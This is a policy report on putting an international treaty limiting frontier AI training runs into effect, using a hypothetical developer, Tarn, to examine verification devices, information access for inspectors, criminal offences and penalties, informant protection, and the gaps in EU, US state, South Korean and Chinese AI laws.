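### Equipment that answers only yes or no

The CWC already uses something close to this. Inspectors bring a portable instrument that can detect listed chemicals at 1 to 10 parts per million but cannot measure how much is there, according to an industry guide from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB* describes the purpose as proving the presence or absence of a particular chemical. The instrument could in principle identify a plant's other products, so its software can report only matches with an agreed list.

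For AI, a sealed device could monitor the traffic on a network cable. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything outside. The slow links can carry answers to customers, but not the heavy traffic between chips in a large training run. A device on each slow link would show a green light if the traffic had stayed below the limit all day. Scher and Thiergart think operators could introduce the slow links with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

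A green light does not rule out smaller training runs. At 40% of full speed, 128 H100s would need 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the device would work well for a treaty that licenses runs above that size. But the same group would reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins in the MIRI draft, in a little over two days. Better methods for training across slow links would weaken the check further. A red light does not establish that a forbidden run took place, since a faulty program can exceed the limit as easily as a forbidden run can. Inspectors would need some access to find out which had happened.

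Even yes-or-no answers reveal a lot if inspectors can keep asking questions. Twenty well-chosen questions are enough to identify one number among a million. The treaty should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors may ask them.

### Who should see what

Most of the disagreement over secrecy becomes easier to handle if the treaty restricts each item of information to the smallest group that needs it. For Tarn's large run, the division could look like this, with each group also seeing what is in the rows above its own.

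| Who sees it | What they see | What checking loses because others do not |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The company, the run number, its size to the nearest power of ten, any violation found | Nothing |
| The treaty body | Exact FLOP, dates, sites, chip serial numbers, hashes of code and data, inspection findings | Researchers, suppliers and former staff cannot spot a false figure |
| The national authority | Risk assessment, security plan, detailed results of dangerous-ability tests, customer names where needed | Other states depend on the home government's judgement |
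| Authorised inspectors and evaluators, on site only | Code, training data and job logs, with weights only inside sealed computers | Nobody can study the evidence at leisure, or with equipment that is not at the site |

The loss at the third level is the most serious politically, because a government may be protecting a domestic company it favors. The treaty body's audits of licensing files would reduce this loss. The auditors could read the files at the national authority's office without taking copies.

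The United States and China would still want to check the declarations themselves. They could send analysts to a reading room at the treaty body's headquarters to study the register but not copy it. An analyst with satellite pictures of a suspicious building could see whether the register listed it. But analysts could not run the whole register through an intelligence agency's computers, so they could miss patterns that show up only across thousands of chip transfers. To find those patterns, the two governments could submit agreed search programs and take away only the matches.

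Keeping code on site makes it harder to notice that two sites are working on the same model. Comparing hashes of the code helps. If Tarn declares two small runs in different countries and the hashes match, the treaty body has a reason to ask whether they are one large run. But a careful cheat would change a character in one copy, which is enough to hide the match, so inspectors who have seen the code at one site should sometimes visit the other.

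Evidence can also disappear before anyone knows it matters. If an informant comes forward two years after a run, inspectors will want to go back to files they were never allowed to copy. The treaty should therefore require Tarn to keep the code, logs and a selection of saved models under seal for five years, while the treaty body keeps the hashes. Storing a thousand saved versions of 10 terabytes each would probably take less than a million dollars' worth of disks, which is very little for a company with $12 billion of chips. The archive would attract thieves, so it should have no network connection and need two keys, one held by Tarn and one by the national authority. If the files are missing when inspectors ask for them, or no longer match their hashes, the treaty should count that as a violation even if the run itself turns out to have been legal.

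## Making prohibited AI development a crime

If Tarn destroys the files it has to keep for inspectors, its home state may have to answer to the other parties to the treaty. But prosecuting anyone at Tarn requires a national criminal law. For chemical weapons, the OPCW's *Article VII* requires states to pass such a law but lets them set the punishment and the state of mind needed for a conviction.

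### Two chemical weapons laws

The U.S. Code's *Prohibited activities*, which Congress added in 1998, and the UK Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* (1996) implement the same duty differently.

| Element | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Developing, making, holding, transferring or using a chemical weapon, or helping someone to do so | Much the same, plus preparing premises or equipment to make one |
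| State of mind | The accused acted "knowingly" | For use, possession and transfer, the accused must prove that they had no reason to suspect, or that they promptly reported |
| Maximum penalty | Any term of years in prison; death or life if someone dies | Life in prison |
| Reach abroad | US nationals, and anyone who attacks US nationals or US government property | UK nationals and companies incorporated in the UK |

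The British offence of preparing premises for making chemical weapons would be a useful model for AI law. It applies to people who build a plant, or let someone else build one on land they occupy, if they intend it to make chemical weapons. A similar offence for data centres would let prosecutors act while Tarn was still installing chips in a secret hall. British courts must also consider the types and quantities of material when deciding whether its purpose was lawful. A court could similarly doubt that someone needed 50,000 H100s to study crop disease.

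Because Article VII sets no minimum penalty, one state could punish an act with a small fine and another could punish the same act with life in prison. An AI treaty should require states to set a maximum sentence of at least several years for deliberate violations, partly because many extradition treaties exclude minor offences.

### Bond v. United States

Congress defined a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, and exempted peaceful purposes. Federal prosecutors used this definition against Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist whose husband had made another woman pregnant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*, Bond repeatedly put toxic chemicals on the woman's mailbox and car doors, and the woman once suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Bond pleaded guilty to possessing a chemical weapon,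 kept the right to appeal and was sentenced to six years in prison.

In 2014 all nine Supreme Court justices agreed to overturn Bond's conviction. Six held that Congress had not clearly indicated that a law about chemical warfare should cover a local assault. Howe recounts in *A narrow reading of chemical weapons ban for Bond* that they worried the government's reading would make a parent a criminal for considering poisoning a goldfish with vinegar. The other three thought that the statute plainly covered Bond but that Congress had no constitutional power to punish this conduct. SCOTUSblog reported Justice Scalia's warning that the majority's "gruesome surgery" would probably leave the law useless for prosecutions. That was too pessimistic, since the following year a federal appeals court upheld a man's conviction under the law for spreading mercury around a hospital.

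The case shows the risk of copying a treaty's definitions into a criminal statute. The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters. That definition alone would include a phone keyboard adapting to its owner, though the draft's FLOP threshold excludes it. But the draft sets no numerical threshold for "dangerous AI activities", which it defines as those that substantially increase the risk of superintelligence. A court would have to narrow that phrase or strike it down, and companies would not know the result until someone had stood trial.

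The MIRI draft presumes that unauthorised runs above its limits aim at superintelligence. This presumption may be useful between governments, but criminal courts should not use it. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court rejected a jury instruction that presumed the accused's intent. The offence should therefore depend on the size of the run and what the accused knew about it, not on whether the accused aimed to create superintelligence.

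The US Supreme Court left open whether a treaty lets Congress pass laws that it otherwise could not. This question matters less for AI than for a quarrel between neighbours, because Congress can regulate interstate and foreign commerce, and a large training run depends on chips bought across borders. An American statute should cite both the treaty power and the commerce power.

### A sample offence and three cases

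The clauses below are an illustration. "Recklessly" means that the person knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason.

> 1. A person must not start, direct or continue a training run that exceeds the treaty's ceiling or lacks a required licence.
> 2. A person who knowingly or recklessly breaches clause 1 commits an offence. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison, a fine, or both.
> 3. A person who supplies compute for such a run commits the same offence if they know what it is for. If they did not know, but failed to make the customer checks that regulations require, the penalty is a fine.
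> 4. An executive who knows of such a run and could stop it, but does not, is liable as if they had directed it.
> 5. It is a defence that the accused stopped their part in the run and told the national authority as soon as practicable after first knowing or suspecting that it was unlawful.
> 6. These clauses apply to acts in this country, and to acts anywhere by its nationals, its companies and the subsidiaries they control.
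> 7. Neither official position nor a superior's order is a defence.

Suppose again that the ceiling is 10^28 FLOP and that runs above 10^26 need a licence.

If Tarn's chief executive orders an unlicensed run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP and has an engineer falsely log it as work for customers, both are guilty, the chief executive under clause 2. A finance director who knew about the run and could have stopped it is guilty under clause 4. Colleagues who saw a convincing forged licence are not guilty, because they neither knew the run was unlicensed nor ignored a serious risk that it was. Whether the company is guilty depends on how the country attributes a person's crime to an employer. American federal courts generally hold a company responsible for the crimes of any employee who acts within the job and partly for the company's benefit, while other legal systems base the company's responsibility on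 the guilt of senior managers. The implementing law should specify the rule.

**An honest overshoot.** Tarn plans a run of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP over 120 days, just under the 10^26 threshold for a licence. The chips work at 44% of full speed instead of the expected 40%, so the run passes the threshold on day 115. An engineer notices on day 116. If Tarn stops and reports the mistake that day, nobody has committed a crime. If the managers learn of the mistake and let the run continue for its last four days, they are knowingly continuing a run that needs a licence. Prosecutors could also argue recklessness if the managers knew that the speed of earlier runs had varied by 10% but left a margin of only 5%. A civil penalty suits the remaining cases, since the authority would not have to prove intent.

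Suppose a new company with no website rents 50,000 H100s for 70 days, enough for about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the cloud provider doesn't ask what they are for. Under a law like the American one, the provider would probably escape conviction unless prosecutors could show that it knew the purpose or deliberately avoided learning it. The British defence would be harder to use, because such a customer gives plenty of reason for suspicion. Clause 3 imposes a fine for failing to make the checks and reserves prison for providers that knew the purpose. Missing checks are easier to prove than knowledge, and the clause avoids making the accused prove their innocence, which some constitutions restrict.

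### Prison, fines, licences and chips

Fines alone are unlikely to stop a company that expects a very large gain. If a secret run would earn Tarn $5 billion and the chance of discovery is one in four, the fine has to exceed $20 billion to make the run unprofitable on average. Tarn's chips cost only $12 billion, so the company might not be able to pay. The American chemical weapons law caps its civil penalty at $100,000 per violation, which is what Tarn loses when its chips stand idle for about 18 minutes.

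Withdrawing a licence is a serious threat to a developer with a legal business, but not to a group that never applied for a licence. The US president can also suspend a violator's right to export goods or technology, after notice and a hearing. A suspension would hurt a developer that sends chips to its own data centres abroad.

Seizing the chips ends the run even if no punishment would deter the people behind it. Under the UK Parliament's Act, officials with a warrant can enter premises and remove a suspected weapon. They then have six months to notify its owner and another six to decide whether to destroy it, and must otherwise return it. That timetable is too slow for AI chips, because six months without them would cost Tarn roughly $1.5 billion, and they may belong to an innocent cloud provider. A judge should review a seizure within days, and sealing the chips in place will often be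 enough.

No study compares these penalties for AI developers, so the best evidence comes from other crimes. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence. A 2016 meta-analysis of corporate crime by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues found the most promising results where regulators combined several measures, such as inspections, education and penalties. Both findings suggest that raising the maximum sentence from 15 years to life would achieve less than hiring more inspectors. Prison still has a use alongside fines, because executives must serve their own sentences, while a company's shareholders can end up paying its fines.

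Scher expects criminalisation to cut work on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. It seems plausible for large companies, whose lawyers and investors would refuse to take part, but less so for a government-backed project, which would have its own money and legal protection. Scher also proposes that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. If signing a false statement were a crime, as it is for executives who certify American company accounts, prosecutors would have a simpler case than one about the research itself.

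### Offenders abroad

Article VII of the CWC requires states to cover conduct abroad only by individuals. Clause 6 therefore follows Britain in also covering companies, and adds their subsidiaries. States often neglect even the narrower duty. In the CWC's early years, an OPCW review found that only 18 of the laws submitted covered nationals abroad. By July 2012, 132 states had penalties but only 116 applied their law abroad, according to OPCW (2012).

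Jurisdiction over people abroad is of little use if no state will hand them over. Article VII provides for "the appropriate form of legal assistance" but does not mention extradition. Most extradition treaties require the act to be a crime in both countries, and a change in thresholds could leave that requirement unmet. Suppose the treaty body lowers the licensing threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP and only one of two states updates its law. A manager who carried out an unlicensed run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in that state could then avoid extradition by moving to the other. Laws that refer to the treaty body's current threshold would prevent this.

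China does not extradite its own citizens, and it has no extradition treaty with the United States. An AI treaty should therefore copy the rule in the 1984 Convention against Torture, under which a state that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite them or submit the case to its own prosecutors. The prosecutors will need evidence from sealed files, which inspectors were not allowed to copy, so the treaty should let a court examine those files and hear the inspectors in closed session.

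### Bans on research

A court can measure the size of a training run, but not how much a research idea contributes to superintelligence. Article VIII of the MIRI draft divides restricted research into "controlled" work, which states monitor, and "banned" work, which they must prevent. The version of Article VIII in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is much broader than the November 2025 version by Scher and colleagues.

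| Research | Book version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Restricted if they improve capabilities or efficiency | Restricted if they "significantly" raise general-purpose models towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the compute it needs |
| Distributed training | All methods, plus those for consumer hardware | Methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored sites, or that evade the thresholds |
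| AI other than machine learning | All of it | Only work that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification |
| AI chips | Better designs and manufacturing | The same |
| Medical and other applied work | No general exemption | Allowed if it does not advance general abilities |

Both versions also forbid parties to publish or teach banned research, so a university lecture could become a violation. An American appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and Germany's constitution protects research and teaching. Scher and colleagues point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it. But they acknowledge that whether the act is constitutional remains unresolved, because the government dropped its 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive*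 before the Supreme Court could rule.

They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but defend it as the lesser evil. They argue that if methods keep improving, ordinary home computers will eventually be able to train dangerous models, and governments would have to monitor everyone's machines or give up the compute limit. They also fear a new approach to AI that needs so few chips that no compute threshold would cover it. These reasons are strong if superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller, or that it will come only from very large training runs, has much less reason to accept the ban.

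The narrower wording addresses part of the objection about academic freedom, since a medical researcher no longer needs to worry about every gain in efficiency. But it makes the vagueness worse. A doctoral student might find a method that saves 15% of the compute on a small model. On a large one it might save nothing or 60%, and Scher cites evidence that the benefit of several important innovations depended on scale. The student cannot know whether the saving is "dramatic" without running the large experiment. Under the book version, the student would at least know that the work is restricted.

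A criminal law could avoid this by punishing only people who continue after a written order to stop. Researchers would register plans in sensitive areas, which Scher recommends mainly to prevent accidental violations, and the authority would have perhaps 14 days to object. Publishing and teaching would not be crimes unless they disclosed findings that the authority had already classified. However, a dangerous idea might spread before the order arrived. Enforcement would be difficult in any case. Scher reports that developers could have used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to find about half of the innovations in two leading models, so prosecutors would depend heavily on witnesses and notebooks.

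Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center began funding peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists in 1994. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for a similar programme to be affordable.

### Protecting informants

The people who know most about a secret training run have usually worked on it, and criminal liability gives them a reason to keep quiet. Clause 5 protects an engineer who reports at once, but not one who waits three months. Competition law offers a remedy. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses, if it meets certain conditions. An AI law could give the same immunity to the first insider who reports a run that the authority does not know about, unless that insider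 ordered it.

The MIRI draft protects suppliers, contractors and officials as well as employees, if they act in good faith and their information is credible. A state that mistreats them, or reveals their identity without authority, breaks the agreement. Scher and colleagues contrast this with nuclear safeguards, which contain no explicit protection for informants. The draft's promise of asylum may need further legal work. The 1951 Refugee Convention covers people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but a state could claim that it was simply prosecuting an informant for leaking secrets.

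Paying informants is more controversial. Scher takes as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, a $1 billion fine on Tarn would earn an informant at least $100 million. Scher and colleagues left rewards out of the draft agreement and warned that other governments might see them as payments to citizens for betraying their country. That objection would largely not apply if informants were paid by their own government for reporting private companies.

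### Government programmes

A government's prosecutors are unlikely to charge the people running its secret AI project, but national law can at least avoid making the project legal. The American chemical weapons statute exempts government agencies only to hold or transfer weapons awaiting destruction, not to develop new ones. Clause 7 is modelled on a section of Botswana Laws' *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* under which official capacity and superior orders are no defence. Scher suggests that leaders also announce publicly that joining a covert project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders.

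Exemptions from inspection can undo much of this. The US implementing act, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (1998), contains a "national security exception" that lets the president refuse an inspection. Under an AI law with the same clause, a government could keep inspectors away from a military training run that the law forbids. A treaty should allow special procedures at military sites, such as inspectors with security clearance, but no exemption from the compute limits or the duty to declare.

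Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity, which the International Criminal Court could try. The United States and China are not members of the court, so it would usually have no jurisdiction over a project that one of them ran on its own territory with its own citizens. For those two governments, the threat of a trial matters less than the risk that the other would discover the project and stop carrying out its own duties under the treaty.

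## Fitting treaty duties onto existing frontier AI laws

Governments that joined an AI treaty would rarely have to write their laws from scratch. The European Union, China, South Korea and three American states already regulate advanced models. These laws mostly cannot fulfil the treaty's duties yet, because they require companies to report on their models but do not limit which models they may train.

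### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm across the EU) once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Tarn's run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would pass it in about 14 hours. But Tarn knows the run's size at the planning stage, so the two weeks should start well before training does.

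The developer must then test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The main change in 2026 came on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and access to a model, and can order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission's simplification proposal of November 2025 mainly sought to delay the rules for high-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants, and did not change the 10^25 presumption.

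The Act regulates products on the European market. It excludes research and development before a model goes on sale, as well as military and national security uses. If Tarn trained a model in Texas and kept it for its own American staff, it would not have to tell the Commission.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later rounds of training. Most of its duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Counting affiliates prevents a large company from avoiding these duties by developing models through a small subsidiary, but a start-up without sales would still be exempt from them.

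A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law lists the topics the framework must address but sets no standard for any of them, so a company with a weak framework can comply fully. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. Every three months, it must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

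New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), follows California's law in most respects but adds a condition on development. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

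The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, with nothing about chips, FLOP or dates, so filing it is not equivalent to getting a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Over Tarn's 120-day run, that would be $120,000, about a hundred-thousandth of what its chips cost. The office can ask for more information by regulation, so it could probably collect much of what a treaty declaration needs without a new statute.

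The third state is Illinois, whose governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. The Act imposes a similar filing duty from January 2027 and requires frameworks from January 2028. It goes further than the other two states' laws by making large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

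The Illinois auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the findings. But the developer chooses the auditor, who checks mainly whether the developer kept its own promises. State officials see only a redacted report. A national authority in the same position could not tell the treaty body much about a developer's security, because it would not have seen the evidence.

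All three laws count the theft of model weights as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, a gap that matters more for a treaty than for consumer protection. If a foreign intelligence service copied Tarn's best model and nobody was hurt, none of these incident rules would require Tarn to report the theft.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer their models there as well as elsewhere. This is persuasive for release reports but less so for training, because New York's law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A training run in Texas falls outside the law until the model reaches New York. The laws' sponsors don't consider them sufficient. In *A Joint Statement of State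 Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues asked developers to agree on a slower pace among themselves, because AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Its safety duties cover models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP in total, a threshold the government set by decree and can change without parliament. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, prepare for incidents and send the results to the science ministry. A company that ignores the ministry's order to comply faces a fine of at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. The Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security.

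China comes closest to licensing, but its rules apply before public release rather than before development. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, examines the model and tests its answers, and the company waits for acceptance before launching. An application built on a model that has already passed needs only a simpler registration with a provincial office.

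This procedure works as a release licence, since the regulator can refuse. However, much of the testing concerns forbidden content, and a model that never criticises the government may still help someone attack a power grid. The measures also exclude research that does not lead to a public service in China, so a Chinese developer could train a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP and use it internally for a year without filing anything. China's draft export controls of October 2026 would not change this, because they concern technology leaving the country.

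### Washington

No US federal statute requires developers to get permission for a training run or to announce one. Even so, the administration has twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, it did so in the summer of 2026 because of fears about cyberattacks, first with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The legal basis in Anthropic's case was export control. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before technology goes abroad or to foreign nationals inside the United States, and a wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison. This power depends on a foreigner getting access, so it would not stop Tarn from training a dangerous model in Texas for use by American staff. The basis for the GPT-5.6 intervention is less clear. Axios calls both episodes improvised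 regulation but cites no statute for this one. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its customers may agree to wait without a formal order.

Congress has so far not enacted a more regular arrangement. Senator Mark Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release, which in Tarn's case would have been after training ended. A Republican objection blocked the bill in September, and Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 1 October). Senator John Kennedy's AI Kill Switch bill also failed to pass that month. Neither bill appears to have advanced by 5 December, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first.

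Several politicians want to remove the state laws first. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on these laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September combined an override with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published two days later, a coalition asked the Senate to set binding standards but let states go further.

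The Senate draft's blocking power would be the nearest thing to a federal licence. Unlike a licence, it would let a company go ahead if officials did nothing.

### The gap table

The table shows the position in December 2026, including the New York and Illinois laws that start in January.

| Jurisdiction | Licence? | Notice to government? | Training or release? | Facilities? | Military work? | Criminal penalties? |
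|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, within two weeks of reaching or foreseeing 10^25 FLOP | Models meant for the EU market, partly during training | No | Excluded | None in the Act |
| California | No | Incidents and internal risk summaries, not runs | Release and internal use | No | Excludes risks from lawful federal activity | No |
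| New York | No, but developers must file a statement first | Yes, of the developer, not of each run | Both in form, mainly release in substance | No | As California; government bodies are also outside the law | No |
| Illinois | As New York, with yearly audits from 2028 | As New York | As New York | No | As New York | No |
| US federal law | Only for exports | No general duty | Foreign access | No general register | No AI-specific limit | Yes, for wilful export violations |
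| South Korea | No | Yes, results of risk work | Both, above 10^26 FLOP | No | Excluded | None for these duties |
| China | In effect, for public services | Yes, before launch | Release to the public | No | Outside the filing rules | Only if the conduct breaks another law |

The facilities column has the most gaps because none of these AI laws would give a treaty body a list of data centres and chips, which most checks on undeclared training start from. A government could add such a register without settling any of the harder disputes about licensing, so it is a sensible first amendment.

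### Turning notice into a licence

Suppose Tarn notifies the Commission in March that it will start its large run in April. The Commission may ask questions and remind Tarn of its duties, but it has no application to refuse, so Tarn starts the run on 1 April. Officials who think the run is reckless must build a case against a company that is acting lawfully. Belfield compares approval of training runs with the approval that regulators require for rocket launches and some biological experiments, where a dissatisfied regulator can stop the activity before it starts.

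New York's filing section shows how little text the change would need. An amended version might read:

> No frontier developer may begin a training run above 10^26 operations until the office has approved it in writing. The office must refuse approval if the applicant does not meet the published criteria. It may attach conditions, order a run to stop, and suspend or withdraw approval.

The most important change is the wording "until the office has approved it", because the company can no longer proceed if the office doesn't respond. The sample also drops the revenue test and would take its criteria from the treaty's common minimum. A penalty of $1,000 a day would have to rise by several orders of magnitude, and deliberate violations would have to be made a criminal offence.

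The administrative change is harder than rewording the law. A few clerks can run an office that only files statements, but an office that approves training runs needs staff who can read a safety case and argue with Tarn's engineers. If a legislature amended the law without increasing the office's budget, the office would either approve runs automatically or build up a long queue of applications.

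### Three routes into national law

A government could amend its existing AI law, pass a separate statute for the treaty, or declare that its current law is equivalent to what the treaty requires. Amendment keeps one regulator and one set of definitions, but it reopens old disputes about the rest of the law. A separate statute can copy the treaty's structure, including declarations and inspections, but it overlaps somewhat with the existing law. A declaration of equivalence requires only a letter, but it is the easiest option to abuse.

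Section 17 of Illinois's Act is a useful model for testing whether laws are equivalent. It lets a developer comply by following a federal law, but only if that law's incident reporting and audits are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. If the developer then breaks the federal rule, it has also broken the state's. A separate Illinois bill would have accepted developers that agreed to be bound by the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act.

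A treaty could apply the same method to each duty. If it required incident reports within 72 hours, the deadlines in New York and Illinois would qualify, but California's 15-day deadline would not. None of the three states' laws would meet a duty covering stolen weights. The treaty body should make this comparison itself and publish it.

Confidentiality rules also need checking for limits on international sharing. Illinois law lets officials share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but does not list any international body. A federal law would have to let the US national authority forward the information it receives to such a body.

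### Shared powers in the European Union

Amending the AI Act would build on the Commission's existing supervision of the largest models across the EU, but the Act's legal basis may not support every treaty duty. The Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. The Court of Justice held that this power has limits in 2000, when it annulled a directive banning most tobacco advertising because much of the ban did nothing to remove obstacles to trade. A licence for models that will be sold in Europe should survive that test, but a ban on training a model that nobody intends to sell is harder to describe as a market rule.

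National security remains the sole responsibility of each member state under the EU treaties, so the Commission could not license a French military training run. The EU can set minimum rules for criminal offences and penalties where such rules are essential to enforcing a common policy, but each country must then write them into its own law.

A separate treaty statute therefore probably means that the EU and its 27 members all join, each for the duties within its powers. Ratification by all of them can take a long time. The EU's trade agreement with Canada has applied only provisionally since 2017 because several national parliaments have not ratified it. An AI treaty could also allow provisional application, at least for declarations, so one parliament could not delay the whole treaty.

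There is a precedent for accepting existing law as equivalent to what a treaty requires. The European Commission announced that the EU would implement the Council of Europe's AI convention through the AI Act. That was reasonable because the convention leaves so much to its parties. But the AI Act does not require licences, register chips or cover military AI, so it could not by itself implement a stricter treaty that demanded these things.

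The best solution is for the treaty text to address the division of powers between the EU and its member states. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets an international organisation such as the EU join, provided it declares which matters its members have transferred to it. An AI treaty should require a similar declaration and make the EU and the member state jointly responsible for anything the declaration leaves unclear. Otherwise, if Tarn trained a model without a licence in a Dutch data centre, the EU and the Netherlands could each claim that the other was responsible.

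### Consent, state laws and takings in the United States

The United States has no federal frontier AI law to amend, and state laws cannot substitute for one. The Constitution bars states from making treaties, and New York cannot license a data centre in Texas. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government may not order state officials to run a federal programme. Illinois could volunteer to help with inspections, but the national authority has to be federal.

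The remaining option is a separate statute. Both houses would have to pass its licensing rules and criminal offences, however the agreement itself is approved. If the president submits the agreement as a treaty, two thirds of the senators present must consent, so 34 can block it. In 1999 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty received 48 votes in favour and 51 against. The president could instead ask both houses to approve the agreement by ordinary majority, as Congress did in 1972 for the first US-Soviet limits on missile launchers. This requires fewer votes in the Senate, but a minority can still delay most bills there, and some senators would object to the method itself.

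The statute should say whether it replaces state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) summarises the position of a group that has contested each federal attempt to override these laws since December 2025. The group is right that a president can't do so alone. In *Medellín*, the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not make Texas carry out an international judgment. But the group's claim about agencies is too broad, because valid federal regulations override conflicting state law when Congress has given the agency that power. A treaty statute needs to displace only the state rules that obstruct the treaty, such as limits on sharing information with inspectors. Stricter state rules on releases don't interfere with the treaty, and keeping them would avoid a dispute that has already helped defeat other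 federal proposals.

Compensation could be the most expensive obstacle. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A rule that limits what Tarn may do with its chips would probably not require payment, because courts weigh such rules case by case and usually give the government wide latitude to restrict the use of movable property. Physically taking the chips is different. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court required payment even for raisins that the government had demanded from growers under a program to support prices. If a treaty required the government to take and destroy lawful chips that Tarn had bought for $12 billion a year earlier, and the chips lose their value evenly over four years, the government could owe about $9 billion.

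A drafter can reduce the cost by requiring chips to be sealed or restricted in use rather than destroyed, and by letting owners sell them to licensed sites. Seizing property after a crime is also much easier to defend than destroying lawful property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court treated a right of entry for union organisers as a taking but said that governments may generally make access for inspections a condition of a permit, which is another reason to put inspectors' access in the licence. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for search warrants when an owner refuses entry, and lets owners sue the United States if an inspector's actions amount to a taking. Both provisions would fit an AI statute with few changes.

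### Party and state in China

China could amend its rules faster than either of the others. It issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, more than a year before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. The government could similarly extend the CAC's filing system to training runs, and the CAC has already refused applications. New criminal offences would need a law from the National People's Congress or its standing committee, which also approves important treaties. Neither body is likely to resist an agreement that the leadership has accepted.

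China's written law might not bind everyone who matters. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission, so the regulator answers to the same leaders who want China to succeed in AI. If those leaders approved a secret training run, the CAC could not realistically refuse it a licence, and Chinese courts would be unlikely to overrule them. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which makes its own regulations, so a civilian government rule might not apply to military laboratories.

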